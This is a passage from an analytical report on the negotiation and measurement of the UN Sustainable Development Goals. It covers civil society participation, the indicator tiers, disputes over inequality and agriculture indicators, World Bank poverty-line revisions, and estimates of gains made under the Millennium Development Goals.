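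According to von Haaren and Berger, the co-chairs of the 2015 talks deliberately used ambiguity to bring positions together, and developing countries sometimes saw this as deceptive. The second claim rests on a single interview, so it is hard to know how widespread the resentment was. Ambiguity also leaves disputes to the officials who have to carry out the agreement, and they have less authority to resolve them. Softer wording seems better than ambiguous wording when both are available, because critics can at least point to what is missing.

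### Were 169 targets too many?

Adding items was the other easy way to keep everyone content, so the list grew, despite the request at Rio for a short one. Britain, Australia and the Netherlands wanted a shorter list focused on poverty, and some academics thought a long one would be too complicated to carry out.

David Malone, then rector of the United Nations University, sharply criticized the goals and targets in a February 2015 essay subtitled "Gruesome Sausage-Making?". He blamed "accumulative drafting", in which negotiators make room for as many speakers as possible. He considered many of the targets unscientific or too sweeping, asked what government could cope with so many, and expected countries to pick from them as if from a menu. Some ambassadors had replied to such criticism that the whole package was mandatory, and that explaining seventeen goals to the public was only a communication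 problem.

The reply about a mandatory package was weak. The International Environment Forum's *Sustainable Development Goals* (2014) notes that the working group's own proposal respected "national policies and priorities", which is close to permission to choose. Malone's evidence was limited too. He wrote before the goals existed, so his argument about governments was a prediction, based largely on the MDGs having been compact and easy to explain. His own account of the MDGs complicates that prediction, because he recalls that little happened after 2002, even with only eight goals, until the G8 group of rich countries announced $40 billion of debt relief in 2005. He also conceded that a menu would not be such a bad result, since Denmark and Cameroon have different problems.

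Defenders of the long list could point to its coverage and to the agreement reached on it. Wu Hongbo, the UN's under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, said in July 2014 that the proposal joined economic, social and environmental issues "like never before", as IISD reported. If the outcome was a balance among competing interests, as Chasek and colleagues judged, each item had a government's support, and removing one would have given other governments a reason to withdraw theirs.

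The record of June 2014 offers some support for this. The co-chairs asked whether to merge the goals on oceans and on land ecosystems, and the vast majority of delegations opposed it. Most also rejected merging climate change with consumption and production. Merging or deleting individual targets was easier, and the group eliminated more than forty before it finished. So there was room to shorten the list, though probably not to the twelve goals the High-Level Panel had proposed.

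It is harder to show that the list's breadth won the support of all 193 states. All of them accepted the list, but several governments recorded reservations in July 2014, and nobody tested whether a shorter list would have failed. The list was also incomplete despite its length. None of its 169 targets mentions artificial intelligence, and none mentions pandemics by name.

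## Who took part, and did their participation change the goals?

Ban Ki-moon called the SDG talks the most inclusive and transparent in the UN's history. Nearly ten million people gave their views through official channels between 2012 and 2015, so the numbers alone give his claim some support. *Taking Democracy to the Next Level*, Carole-Anne Sénit's 2017 doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, provides the fullest evidence on whether their participation changed anything.

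Sénit compared the people who took part in three large consultations with the world's population. She also interviewed 69 people, including 16 government representatives, 10 UN officials and 42 people from civil society (campaign groups, charities and other organisations outside government and business). To look for influence, she followed the target on income inequality through the talks, checking whether campaigners put a proposal to negotiators, whether the negotiators received it, and whether positions or drafts then moved in the same direction. She chose this target because governments disagreed about it, which makes outside influence easier to detect.

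She accepts that this method cannot prove that any one intervention was decisive. Her interviewees were also disproportionately insiders. She found many of them through other interviewees, and 29 of the 42 from civil society worked for organisations based in richer countries.

### Small countries

Sharing seats put small countries on a more equal footing with large ones. Nauru and Palau, with fewer than 20,000 people each, shared a seat with Papua New Guinea, and the United States had to share one too. IISD's *Taking Stock* reports that at the September 2015 summit, Cyprus thanked Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had shared its seat in the working group. This shows that the arrangement was popular, but not that it changed the text.

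The climate goal is better evidence. Sénit found that when the working group began negotiating in March 2014, almost nobody except Bangladesh, Bhutan and the bloc of least developed countries supported a separate climate goal. The Solomon Islands, Mexico and Peru joined them in April. By June the United States, France, Germany and others had moved from opposition to neutrality, and in the final hours the G77 supported the goal. Small and poor countries kept the proposal alive until larger ones accepted it. They may not have persuaded the larger countries, since two of Sénit's interviewees attributed the late changes to trade-offs between governments, some of them on unrelated matters such as UN appointments.

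Discussions among seventy countries were sometimes long and repetitive, according to the insiders' history reviewed in One Country. Small delegations were also short of expertise, and campaigners often helped them work out their positions. This was one of the more effective ways for outsiders to get an idea into the talks.

### Organised groups

Since the Earth Summit of 1992 the UN has sorted outside organisations into nine "major groups", including women, farmers, trade unions, indigenous peoples, business and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). From May 2013 the working group's co-chairs held a one-hour hearing with the major groups on most mornings of its sessions. The major groups could also watch the sessions and comment on drafts.

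The hearings had 216 speakers from 56 countries. Sénit found that 64 per cent of the speakers came from the most developed countries, which had 17 per cent of the world's population, and that a quarter lived in New York. About 61 per cent spoke for international NGOs or global coalitions, and only 11 per cent for grassroots organisations. These figures are approximate, because Sénit had to fill gaps in her survey from professional networking sites and still lacked data on about one speaker in seven.

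Lack of money kept many people out. The UN office that ran the hearings had two officers and no separate budget, and at first it could not pay for anyone's travel. Only 8 per cent of those at the first hearings came from developing countries. A European Union grant later paid for six to eight people to attend. An organiser for the indigenous peoples' group told Sénit that the group could bring one or two people to a session, while the women's group brought 10 to 20.

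Language barriers and lack of time also made it harder to take part. The hearings had no interpreters, and the UN did not have time to translate important drafts from English. Sessions came roughly once a month, which left participants little time to get visas or consult their members. One participant complained that organisers asked for "input today for tomorrow".

The hearings seem to have had little effect even for those who got in. They took place while governments were meeting in their own blocs to prepare for the day. A government representative told Sénit that campaigners win support by discussing an issue with a negotiator over coffee, and seldom through formal presentations. Csaba Kőrösi, one of the co-chairs, estimated that about 80 per cent of meetings took place between sessions. Some were social, such as the more than two dozen off-the-record breakfasts that the Bahá'í International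 Community, a religious organisation, held for diplomats, UN officials and campaigners at its New York offices.

The groups' clearest success in changing the text was the return of the inequality goal, which the co-chairs had merged into the goals on poverty and growth. Several coalitions wrote a statement defending it, and 175 organisations signed within 48 hours. Brazil, Denmark and Norway also wanted the goal, so the campaigners deserve only part of the credit.

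They had much less influence on what the goal required. They had asked for a numerical target, limits on wealth at the top, and taxes to bring that about, but got none of these. Sénit (2016), in *What influence does civil society have on the "Agenda 2030"?*, adds that the adopted target's wording allows inequality to keep growing until 2029.

Timing mattered as well. One campaigner credited the goal on cities to the Communitas Coalition, which submitted its papers early in the stocktaking phase, when governments did not yet know what they wanted. Later, delegates had instructions from their capitals and could not depart from them. The more radical ideas failed at every stage. Sénit analysed 122 statements and papers from the talks and found that arguments for limits to growth, or for fundamental reform of the world economy, came almost entirely from civil society. Governments sometimes used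 the same phrases without adopting the proposals.

The groups made their largest gains in the rules on their own access. In March 2013 they proposed a formal role for themselves in the working group, and the co-chairs accepted part of the proposal. When the working group finished, they lobbied to keep these gains, and the General Assembly decided that the 2015 talks should build on the same practices.

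### The public

UN agencies organised national consultations in about 100 countries (Sénit counts 88) and 11 thematic consultations. The thematic consultations produced briefs for both the High-Level Panel and the working group. But according to von Haaren and Berger, the results of the national consultations reached neither body, and governments did not use them in the 2015 talks.

The UN also ran My World, a survey that opened in December 2012. It asked people which six of 16 issues would make the most difference to them and their families. The list included better health care, reliable energy at home, and "an honest and responsive government". Respondents could add one issue of their own, but the organisers did not explain on the website how they would analyse these additions.

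Before the Rio conference of June 2012, Brazil and UNDP held the Rio Dialogues. More than 10,000 people joined the online discussions, and over 55,000 voted on the 100 recommendations that came out of them. The table shows Sénit's figures for who took part in that vote, the morning hearings and My World.

| | Rio Dialogues vote | Morning hearings | My World | World population, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
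| People | Over 55,000 | 216 speakers | About 9 million | – |
| Countries | 193 | 56 | 194 | – |
| From the most developed countries | 68% | 64% | 5% | 17% |
| Women | 47% | 67% | 48% | 49.6% |
| Young people | 31% under 35 | 18% under 30 | 78% under 30 | 60% under 35; 53% under 30 |

My World reached poorer and younger people because it did not rely on the internet. More than 1,000 partner organisations took paper ballots to places such as markets and schools, and collected over 80 per cent of the votes. The respondents were still not a fair sample of the world, because three quarters of them lived in Mexico, Nigeria, India, Pakistan or Sri Lanka, which together had a quarter of the world's population. The number of votes from each country depended heavily on how hard the partners there worked.

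Governments mainly used the survey to support positions they already held. The United States, Canada and Israel cited it in three sessions when arguing for a goal on governance. Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom reminded the working group that 1.6 million voters had put honest government and freedom from violence among their top seven issues. These appeals may have helped Goal 16, on peace and justice, survive, but Sénit found no sign that the survey changed any government's mind, and one campaigner called it "theater".

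The Rio Dialogues had even less chance of affecting the text, because their recommendations went to meetings of leaders that began on 20 June 2012, after delegates had settled the conference's agreement.

### Why the most open channels had the least effect

Sénit found that the channels open to most people had the least influence, while the most effective ones were informal, early and limited to a few. Her journal article *Leaving no one behind?* (2020) reports the same result and calls it a "democracy–influence paradox".

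Sénit's explanation is partly that nobody had said how negotiators would use the results. My World's website did not tell people whether or how their votes would feed into the talks. Its respondents could not hold anyone to account for ignoring them, and governments lost nothing by it. She recommends that the UN present a summary of each consultation in the plenary and then tell participants what became of their proposals.

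This explanation is probably incomplete, because the morning hearings were linked to the talks and still changed little. The co-chairs summarised the hearings for governments, and one draft listed who supported each target. Negotiators listened more to people they met often and trusted, and few people could afford to be in New York every month. Sénit's interviewees included 17 professional lobbyists, who have an interest in believing that personal contact works, but government representatives also told her that it does.

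The survey questions also limited what My World could do. Negotiators already knew that people want good schools. They were arguing over who would pay and whether commitments should include numerical targets, which a ranking of 16 issues could not settle.

### The last weekend

Accounts differ over how open the 2015 talks were. Von Haaren and Berger describe them as closed to the public, apart from regular dialogues with civil society and business. But Bhumika Muchhala of Third World Network wrote in the Guardian article *Last-minute lack of transparency weakens sustainable development goals* (2015) that until the evening of 31 July, observers could attend the sessions and the UN broadcast them. She was there, so her account is more likely to be right.

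The plenary met that night and ran until 4.45 on Saturday morning. Macharia Kamau, one of the co-chairs, then announced a break so that a small group could finish the wording on climate change. According to IISD, the break lasted about 36 hours, and informal talks on several other subjects went on around the building. Muchhala, Sengupta and Chee (2015), in *Consensus on post-2015 development agenda struck behind closed doors*, say that only ambassadors and key negotiators could take part. A few of them passed news to a few campaigners. Von Haaren and Berger, on the other hand, write that outside groups were in the negotiating room in the final days. They may have been present at the plenary but not at the smaller meetings, where governments changed the text in at least three important places:

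- **Genetic resources.** Two targets had promised to "ensure" fair sharing of the benefits from genetic resources, such as plants that companies use to develop medicines. The United States, which is not a party to the UN's biodiversity convention, reportedly refused to accept the agenda unless the word became "promote". Thirteen countries objected, but the Americans got their change.
- **Debt.** A new sentence made borrowing countries responsible for keeping their debts sustainable. Muchhala's Guardian article quoted only that half of it. The other half says that lenders must not undermine a country's ability to manage its debts, so the change was milder than she suggested.
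- **Human rights.** African and Arab governments objected to a paragraph on discrimination. Negotiators replaced it with one from the 2012 Rio agreement, which leaves out age, ethnicity and migration status.

Kamau called the human rights changes "small language editorial issues", which is hard to accept because governments had fought over them for days. Developing countries did make some gains that weekend, including more detail on the new body for sharing technology.

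Bargaining in the open might have failed. The talks had already overrun, and Susana Malcorra, Ban's chief of staff, told delegates afterwards that everyone had at some point thought agreement would never happen. Sénit warns that when campaigners quote delegates on social media, governments may become less frank in open sessions and move the real discussion elsewhere.

In July 2014 a powerful country made late demands but dropped them rather than raise them in front of everyone. In August 2015 the United States could make its demand in private. Nobody can know whether it would have backed down or walked out if it had had to do so in public, and more was at stake in 2015 because governments were agreeing a final text rather than a proposal. Negotiating in private probably helped governments to finish, but it also favoured those that could credibly threaten to withhold their agreement.

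### Access since 2015

The rules of the High-level Political Forum, the yearly UN meeting on the SDGs, let the major groups attend official meetings, speak and submit papers. The 2024 negotiations on the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging UN agreement that has the Global Digital Compact as an annex, were less open. Civil society could send in proposals and attend a conference in Nairobi, but it could not take part in the talks between governments. The Pact asks the Forum to consider in September 2027 how to advance sustainable development up to and beyond 2030.

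Civil society's access was in dispute again at the Forum of July 2026. CIVICUS's *SDGs* (2026) argues that governments shut civil society out of the reviews of their progress. CIVICUS is a party to the dispute, as an international alliance of civil society organisations that helped to coordinate the NGO group during the SDG talks. Its strongest evidence is that a government can report on its own progress without consulting anyone or checking its claims against independent data. CIVICUS rates 17 of the 36 countries that reported in 2026 as severely restricting the right to organise and protest. The European Union also regretted that the Forum's declaration did not go further on civil society's participation.

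Ali Jillani, who helps to lead the major groups' advocacy, describes a workshop and other events that they held in New York, so "shut out" is too strong for the whole meeting (CIVICUS interview, *The post-2030 framework has to be transformative in scope*, September 2026). But the older obstacles remain. Sénit writes in a later book chapter, *Civil society*, that a lack of resources and diversity, along with shrinking civic freedoms, limits what such groups can do. Jillani says that groups in poorer countries feel a great deal was sacrificed to reach agreement on the SDGs. They want a stronger voice in the formal talks on a successor, which begin in 2027.

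## How were disputes over measurement handled?

Governments could end most of their arguments about the goals by adopting a text, but arguments about measurement lasted longer because somebody still had to choose a statistic for each target, collect the figures and decide what counted as success. Those choices had already mattered a great deal under the MDGs.

### Did the MDGs set Africa up to fail?

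By 2005 the UN and the World Bank were routinely saying that sub-Saharan Africa would miss every MDG. Clemens and Moss (2004), in *Setting Up Africa for Failure*, had warned that the goals would make the continent look like a failure even though it was making impressive progress in many ways. Easterly (2009), in *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa*, examined each goal and blamed the predicted failure on arbitrary choices in the goals' design.

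The poverty target was to halve the poverty rate. In Easterly's example, a Latin American rate that falls from 10 to 5 per cent meets the target, while an African rate that falls from 50 to 35 per cent misses it, even though the share of people who escaped poverty is three times as large. Halving the rate is also harder where most people are poor. Easterly calculated that each 1 per cent of growth in average income cuts the poverty rate by about 0.5 per cent in the poorest countries and by about 4 per cent in the richest. With 1 per cent growth, a rate of 50 per cent in one of the poorest countries would fall only to 49.75 per cent, while a rate of 10 per cent in one of the richest would fall to 9.6 per cent.

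Africa therefore needed extraordinary growth to be "on track". In 2007 the Africa Progress Panel, a group of statesmen led by Kofi Annan, called the continent's growth of 5.4 per cent "far short" of the 7 per cent Africa needed. Easterly pointed out that growth of 5.4 per cent, if sustained until 2015, would be in the top fifth of all ten-year growth rates recorded since 1965.

The education target was designed differently but led to the same judgement. It required every country to have all children completing primary school by 2015, regardless of its starting level. In 2003 the World Bank described Burkina Faso as "seriously off-track", although the country had expanded primary schooling at more than twice the historical rate of Western countries. The target for equal numbers of girls and boys in school partly overlapped with this one, so regions that had achieved universal primary schooling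 got credit for it twice.

Measuring progress from 1990 helped countries that had done well in the 1990s and hurt those that had not. Suppose a country's poverty rate was 50 per cent in 1990 and had risen to 55 per cent by 2001. To reach its 2015 target of 25 per cent, it would have had to cut the rate by 5.5 per cent a year from 2001, compared with 2.7 per cent a year if it had made steady progress from 1990.

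Jan Vandemoortele, who had co-chaired the group that compiled the MDGs, thought people were misusing them. In a news report reposted by Poverty News Blog (2008), he said that only the world as a whole could be "on track", because the drafters had based the numbers on global trends, not regional or national ones. He was probably right about what the drafters intended. But the UN's yearly reports gave results by region and by country, so that intention made little difference to how governments and donors used the targets.

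Easterly's argument is stronger against the claim that Africa was failing than against the targets themselves. He accepted that the goals had brought attention and aid. A fixed target level also has a justification that a measure of the speed of progress lacks, because a rapid rise in a country's enrolment does not help a child who is still out of school.

A change of method could also reverse a reported trend. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had estimated that the number of hungry people rose from about 850 million around 1990 to about a billion in 2009. In 2012 it revised its method, and the new series showed a fall from about a billion around 1990 to under 900 million. The hunger target, which had looked out of reach, now looked achievable. The FAO had reasons for the revision, including better data on food supplies, but it made the change three years before the deadline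 and altered the baseline as well as the latest figure.

### Targets without numbers

Statisticians offered lessons from these disputes to the people drafting the SDGs. A UN team advised in 2013 that targets should be quantifiable where possible, with realistic numbers based on past and current trends. The drafters mostly went against this advice. According to von Haaren and Berger, they based targets on the outcomes they wanted rather than on past trends. For instance, every country is supposed to reduce under-five mortality to 25 per 1,000 births or lower, the kind of fixed-level target that Easterly thought unfair to countries starting far behind.

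The best account of the statisticians' part is *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), by the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (the indicator group, or IAEG-SDGs in UN documents), which later chose the indicators. It reports that negotiators consulted statisticians late and usually at short notice. Statisticians wrote 29 background notes for the Open Working Group and met its members informally in December 2013. They also matched possible indicators to the draft targets and checked whether data existed, but they sent this work to the co-chairs on 17 June 2014, about a month before the Working Group finished. None of these contributions was part of the decision-making. Statisticians wrote this account and have an interest in concluding that negotiators should have listened to them, but the dates support their account.

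According to von Haaren and Berger, the 2015 compromise that replaced the placeholder "x" still left in some draft targets with "substantially" was part of a trade. The G77 agreed to revise targets, and the United States accepted a reference to the right to development, which the G77 had long wanted.

The compromise made results harder to judge. Suppose renewable energy's share of the world's energy rises from 18 to 24 per cent by 2030. This would clearly miss the target in the June 2014 draft, which called for the share to double. The adopted target calls for a substantial increase, so governments could reasonably disagree about whether it had been met.

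Only about 30 per cent of the SDG targets specify a number to reach. Organisations that assess progress on the others have to set their own benchmarks, so the UN, the EU's statistical office and the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network that publishes a yearly ranking, can reach different conclusions about the same goal.

### Handing the indicators to national statisticians

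The indicator group could not fix any of this, because governments had ruled out changes to the goals and targets. Its job was to find a statistic for each target as written.

The UN Statistical Commission, in which national statistical offices set international standards, created the group in March 2015 and gave it until March 2016 to deliver a complete set of indicators. The group first met in June, with about nine months left. International agencies had led the work on indicators under the MDGs. The Commission wanted countries to feel that the new figures were theirs, so this time the members were national statistical offices, while agencies, regional bodies and civil society attended as observers.

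The group began with 304 proposed indicators, which agencies had suggested and 70 national statistical offices had quickly assessed. It held three open consultations between August and December 2015 and received more than 12,000 comments from over 400 organisations. It had hoped for one indicator per target but soon gave this up because many targets covered several things. The Commission accepted the list in March 2016 as a "practical starting point" and adopted a refined version a year later. The General Assembly endorsed it in July 2017, almost two years after it adopted the goals.

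Each indicator also has one or more custodian agencies, usually a UN body or the World Bank. The custodian develops the method, gathers figures from countries, checks them with national statisticians, and calculates regional and global totals. Under the MDGs, these duties were often implicit.

The new division of labour caused friction. Agencies that had run the MDG statistics thought national offices misunderstood their role. National offices objected when agencies published modelled estimates in place of missing national data, and wanted to approve the figures for their own countries. Some disputes blocked publication. According to IAEG-SDGs, relations improved once the group had agreed procedures, but "country-led" had never had a clear meaning. It could refer to different powers, such as choosing an indicator, producing the data, checking it or reporting it globally.

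### The three tiers

Many of the proposed indicators could not yet be calculated. In 2016 the group sorted them into three tiers by whether an agreed method and regular data existed. An indicator whose components fall in different tiers counts as multi-tier. The table gives the counts at adoption, from IAEG-SDGs, and in 2026, from the UN Statistics Division, the group's secretariat.

| Tier | Meaning | At adoption | 30 March 2026 |
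|---|---|---|---|
| I | Agreed method; regular data from at least half of countries, covering at least half of the population, in every region where the indicator is relevant | 83 | 165 |
| II | Agreed method, but countries do not produce data regularly | 59 | 61 |
| III | No agreed method yet | 83 | 0 |
| Multi-tier | Components in different tiers | 5 | 8 |
| Total | | 230 | 234 |

More than a third of the indicators that governments adopted to track the SDGs had no agreed method. Governments acknowledged this and adopted them anyway, which gave agencies a reason to develop the missing methods. Between 2017 and 2019, the expert group responsible for the indicators reassessed the tiers of almost 100 of them, and by 2020 none was left in Tier III, the category for indicators without an agreed method. This was fast for official statistics, where agreeing on a method often takes many years.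 The fall to zero slightly overstates the progress, because the group could also change or drop indicators that proved unworkable.

An indicator can also be classed as Tier I when nearly half of the countries in a region produce no regular data on it. For the goals on gender, cities, climate, and peace and justice, less than 30 per cent of the data needed to show a trend since 2015 exist. A lack of money is one reason. Estimates from 2015 and 2016 put the yearly cost of measurement at $1 billion to $3 billion, depending on what was included, and the IAEG-SDGs reports that most of the extra funding countries and agencies expected never arrived.

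### The reviews of 2020 and 2025

The indicators can change without a new negotiation over the goals. The Statistical Commission approves small refinements each year, such as clearer wording. The indicator group also carried out comprehensive reviews in 2020 and 2025, when it could add indicators and replace or adjust those that measured their target badly, lacked data or had proved unworkable. UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* lists almost all of these rounds in the heading of the official list, so anyone can trace when the list changed.

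Both reviews followed rules intended to keep the framework stable. The group was to avoid adding to countries' workload and to take account of what they had already spent on collecting data. The rules for 2025 were stricter. They allowed changes only in exceptional cases and did not let the framework grow. Any proposed indicator needed an agreed method and existing data for enough of the world.

Those rules made sense with five years left, since a new statistic would have produced few figures before 2030. But they would have excluded every indicator that started in Tier III in 2016. In 2025 a subject without data could not get an indicator, and countries seldom collect data on a subject that has no indicator. The framework therefore became less open to new subjects over time.

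### Technical work under political pressure

Although the indicator group was formally a technical body, its members have since described working under pressure. Governments instructed some of them to oppose indicators on politically sensitive subjects, and some agencies lobbied national ministries for indicators whose methods the group doubted. The pressure eased in later years, according to IAEG-SDGs. Von Haaren and Berger judge that the indicator stage was more politicised than the Open Working Group had been, which is surprising because the working group consisted of diplomats.

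Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, a development economist, and Desmond McNeill of the University of Oslo led a group of researchers who followed several goals from the negotiations to the choice of indicators. In *Knowledge and Politics in Setting and Measuring the SDGs* (2019), they found that many goals lost some of their ambition when targets and indicators were chosen. Sometimes this happened because a good indicator was hard to define. In other cases, they argue, people used indicators to "reorient or pervert the meaning of the goal". Two of their case studies show how hard it can be to separate these explanations.

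#### Inequality

Governments had fought over whether to have a goal on inequality, and Fukuda-Parr's case study covers the quieter dispute over how to measure it. Economists usually describe inequality with statistics on the whole distribution of income, such as the Gini coefficient, or on its two ends, such as the Palma ratio. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. The Palma ratio divides the income share of the richest 10 per cent by that of the poorest 40 per cent.

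The SDGs' main income target uses neither measure. It compares the poorest 40 per cent with the national average, a World Bank measure called "shared prosperity" that the Bank had made one of its own two goals in 2013. Unlike the Palma ratio, this measure can show progress while the richest pull away from the poorest. Fukuda-Parr (2019), in *Keeping Out Extreme Inequality from the SDG Agenda*, argues that inserting it was a strategic move that turned a goal about inequality into one about including the poor, on grounds its supporters presented as technical.

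Motives are difficult to prove, but a purely practical explanation is less likely because the Gini coefficient would have been at least as easy to measure. It needs one household survey, while a growth rate for the poorest 40 per cent needs two comparable surveys, some years apart. IISD reports that the growth indicator met the data requirements for Tier I only in 2024, nine years after governments adopted the goals.

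The negotiators were mainly responsible for this, not the statisticians, because they had written the shared prosperity measure into the target in 2014 and the indicator group had to follow its wording. Social Watch's *SDG targets risk missing the mark on inequality* (2016) reports an objection from the Center for Economic and Social Rights, a campaign group, that the goal had no robust measure of economic inequality. It appeared in the week the Statistical Commission met to consider the final list of indicators, well over a year too late to change the target.

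#### Sustainable agriculture

The indicator for sustainable farming is the share of farmland under "productive and sustainable agriculture". *The Contested Discourse of Sustainable Agriculture* (McNeill, 2019) describes two camps that both apply those words to their own approach. Supporters of industrial agriculture want large farms and higher yields, with more fertiliser and pesticide. Supporters of agro-ecology think such methods damage the environment and can't last. A simple indicator would have had to favour one camp, for example by counting farmland treated with less than a certain amount of pesticide.

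The FAO, the custodian agency, found wording that did not favour either side. It then organised the technical work, which produced nine sub-indicators in place of one number. In November 2017 it asked the indicator group to move the indicator from Tier III to Tier II, and the group refused. Writing in 2018, McNeill feared that the indicator would never be used for global monitoring, and that the chance to use the SDGs to challenge industrial farming would be lost.

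He was too pessimistic about the first of these. The framework has had no Tier III indicators since 2020, and this one is still in it. His main objection is stronger, because an indicator that both camps can accept puts little pressure on either. But farming affects soil, water, wages and profits, and a single number would have hidden much of that. The nine parts were a political compromise and also a reasonable description of the subject. Collecting data on all of them is a burden for countries, though, and complex indicators like this one still tend to have gaps.

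#### Other indicators

*A very major achievement*, the University of Oslo's summary of the research project, gives plainer examples. The indicators for the target on equal access to justice for all cover only criminal justice, computer skills stand in for work skills in general, and free education has no indicator. Campaigners made similar complaints at the time. Adams, Bissio and Judd (2016) wrote in *Measuring Accountability* that the proposed list of indicators was narrowing the 2030 Agenda and limiting its universality.

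These critics wanted the most demanding version of each goal, so they were likely to see any modest indicator as a defeat. Outside pressure sometimes made the list stronger. Civil society groups helped add an indicator on deaths in armed conflict, although several governments had reason to dislike it and no standard method existed for measuring it. Statisticians later developed one, and the UN now has an international standard for counting such deaths.

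### "Monitoring" or "follow-up and review"

Governments also argued in 2015 over what to call the process of checking progress. Western countries favoured strong monitoring and accountability. The G77 and China preferred "follow-up and review" for the goals, which sounded less like inspection by outsiders. Von Haaren and Berger explain that some poorer countries feared they would miss the goals, and others thought strict monitoring would limit their freedom to make their own policies.

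The G77 wanted closer checks on the means of implementation, which it expected richer countries to provide. Each side therefore wanted strict scrutiny of the other's promises and lighter scrutiny of its own. The G77 had some reason for this, since the rich countries' promises under the MDGs had been the vaguest.

The 2030 Agenda uses the term "follow-up and review", and countries report voluntarily. Statisticians kept using "monitoring" for their own work, as in the title of the indicator group's 2026 paper. So the UN measures progress in detail, with more than three million data points in its SDG database by 2025, but no body has the authority to tell a government that it is failing.

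### How many people are poor?

The first target of the first SDG is to end extreme poverty everywhere by 2030, "currently measured as people living on less than $1.25 a day". This is one of the few numbers in the SDGs that has since changed, which the word "currently" allowed for. The World Bank, which produces the estimates, raised its international poverty line to $1.90 within weeks of the 2015 summit, to $2.15 in 2022 and to $3.00 in June 2025.

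Part of each rise is inflation, since the $1.25 line is in 2005 prices, the $2.15 line in 2017 prices and the $3.00 line in 2021 prices. The rest comes from how the World Bank sets the line, which its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains. Bank staff collect the national poverty lines of low-income countries, convert them to a common currency using purchasing power parities (exchange rates that allow for differences in the cost of living), and take the median. In 2025 the median of the 23 countries' lines was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. The Bank counts as poor everyone whose estimated daily income or consumption is below that amount.

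Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) shows what the change did to the figures for a single year, 2024.

| Poverty line | Income data | People in extreme poverty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.15 (2017 prices) | Before June 2025 | 692 million |
| $2.38 (2021 prices), the old line plus inflation | After June 2025 | About 540 million |
| $3.00 (2021 prices) | After June 2025 | 817 million |

The first step in the table changes only the data. New surveys, above all in India, and new prices showed that the world's poorest people could afford more than the Bank had thought, which lowered the count by about 150 million. The second step changes only the poverty line, which adds about 277 million. The published total therefore rose by 125 million, although nobody had become poorer and the evidence on incomes had improved. The same update lowered the 2022 figure for South Asia by 45 million and raised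 the one for sub-Saharan Africa by 111 million.

The international poverty line rose from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, but inflation and new price comparisons would have taken it only to $2.46. Most of the remaining increase came from countries, mainly in West Africa, that had raised their national lines. They had begun to use more detailed household surveys, which recorded more spending, especially on things other than food, so they raised their estimates of what a basic living costs. Mali's line rose from $1.95 to $3.41.

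Whether raising the poverty line moved the goalposts is disputed. In 2022, as Development Initiatives reports, the World Bank said that its new line would not move them, and the share of people in extreme poverty barely changed, from 9.3 to 9.1 per cent. In 2025 the Bank again stressed that its method was the same. World Bank staff wrote that the higher line did not reflect rising ambitions but "better measured cost of basic needs in the poorest countries". Our World in Data accepts that the Bank applied its method consistently, but concludes that the change still shifted the goalposts for the first SDG.

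Both are right, since the method stayed the same while the amount a person needs to escape extreme poverty rose by about a quarter after inflation. But not every poor country has the new kind of survey. If older surveys record too little spending, some people in countries that still use them may be counted as below $3.00 when they actually spend more. The median is also a little fragile. According to Our World in Data, the Bank's researchers found that national lines now cluster around either $2.00 or $3.40, although other ways of calculating the line gave similar results.

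The new poverty line has little practical effect on the target itself, which is for nobody to be in extreme poverty in 2030. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*, part of the UN's 2026 progress report, which now uses the $3.00 line, projects that about 9 per cent of the world will be. The world would miss the target under the old line too. A target to halve the rate, like the one in the MDGs, would have been more sensitive to the change, because the Bank recalculates the whole series back to 1990. Its update raised the 1990 poverty rate by 6 percentage points and the 2022 rate by only 1.5. This made the world look further from ending poverty but made past progress look faster, with 1.5 billion people having escaped since 1990 instead of 1.3 billion.

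The arrangement let the World Bank update the measure for new prices and better surveys without negotiations among 193 governments. But a routine calculation at the Bank then changed the meaning of those governments' best-known promise without any of them voting on it. The Bank limited the damage by revising all past years on the same basis and continuing to publish estimates in 2017 prices, so anyone can compare the old and new figures.

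Smaller revisions continue. In September 2025 the World Bank (2025) raised its estimate of the 2024 poverty rate from 10.0 to 10.3 per cent, and in March 2026 the World Bank (2026) raised it again, to 10.4 per cent. For 2026, the UN's progress report gives 826 million people in extreme poverty, while the World Bank's *Poverty* page, which reflects a later update, gives 811 million.

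## Did the new goals change what governments did, and did they keep up with events after 2015?

Better statistics can show that fewer children are dying, but not whether the goals contributed. To test that, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the goals. Every developing country had the MDGs at the same time, so there is no group of countries without them for comparison.

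### Did progress speed up after 2000?

In *Change of Pace*, McArthur and Rasmussen (2017) compared countries' progress under the MDGs with their own earlier trends. For each indicator, they measured how fast countries were improving before the MDGs, usually between 1990 and 2000, and projected that rate forward to 2015. They then counted the countries that had sped up, tested whether the average rate of progress had changed, and estimated how many more lives were saved than if the earlier rates had continued.

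Suppose that in 2000 a country loses 100 of every 1,000 children before the age of five, and that this rate has been falling by 2 per cent a year. At that pace it would reach about 74 by 2015. If the decline speeds up to 4 per cent a year, it would reach about 54 instead. The method counts the gap of 20 deaths per 1,000 births, and the smaller gaps in earlier years, as lives saved by faster progress, whether or not the goals caused it.

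A year later the two researchers revised their figures with newer data and summarised them in Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* (2018).

| Gains beyond earlier trends, to 2015 | 2017 estimate | 2018 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Children under five | 8.8–17.3 million lives | 9.7–18.7 million lives |
| HIV/AIDS | 8.7 million lives | 7.7 million lives |
| Tuberculosis | 3.1 million lives | 3.2 million lives |
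| Mothers | 0.4–0.6 million lives | 0.4–0.7 million lives |
| All lives saved | 21.0–29.7 million | 20.9–30.3 million |
| Extra children finishing primary school | 111 million | At least 74 million |

About two thirds of the lives saved were in sub-Saharan Africa. China and India accounted for only about a fifth, which weakens the common objection that they produced most of the progress and would have done so anyway. The schooling figure fell by a third in one year, so these estimates depend heavily on the underlying data.

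Other areas did much worse. In 2015, 99 million fewer people had safe water and 169 million more were undernourished than if the trends of the 1990s had continued. Extreme poverty fell faster than before, but only 36 countries had enough data for a proper comparison. Developing countries lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015.

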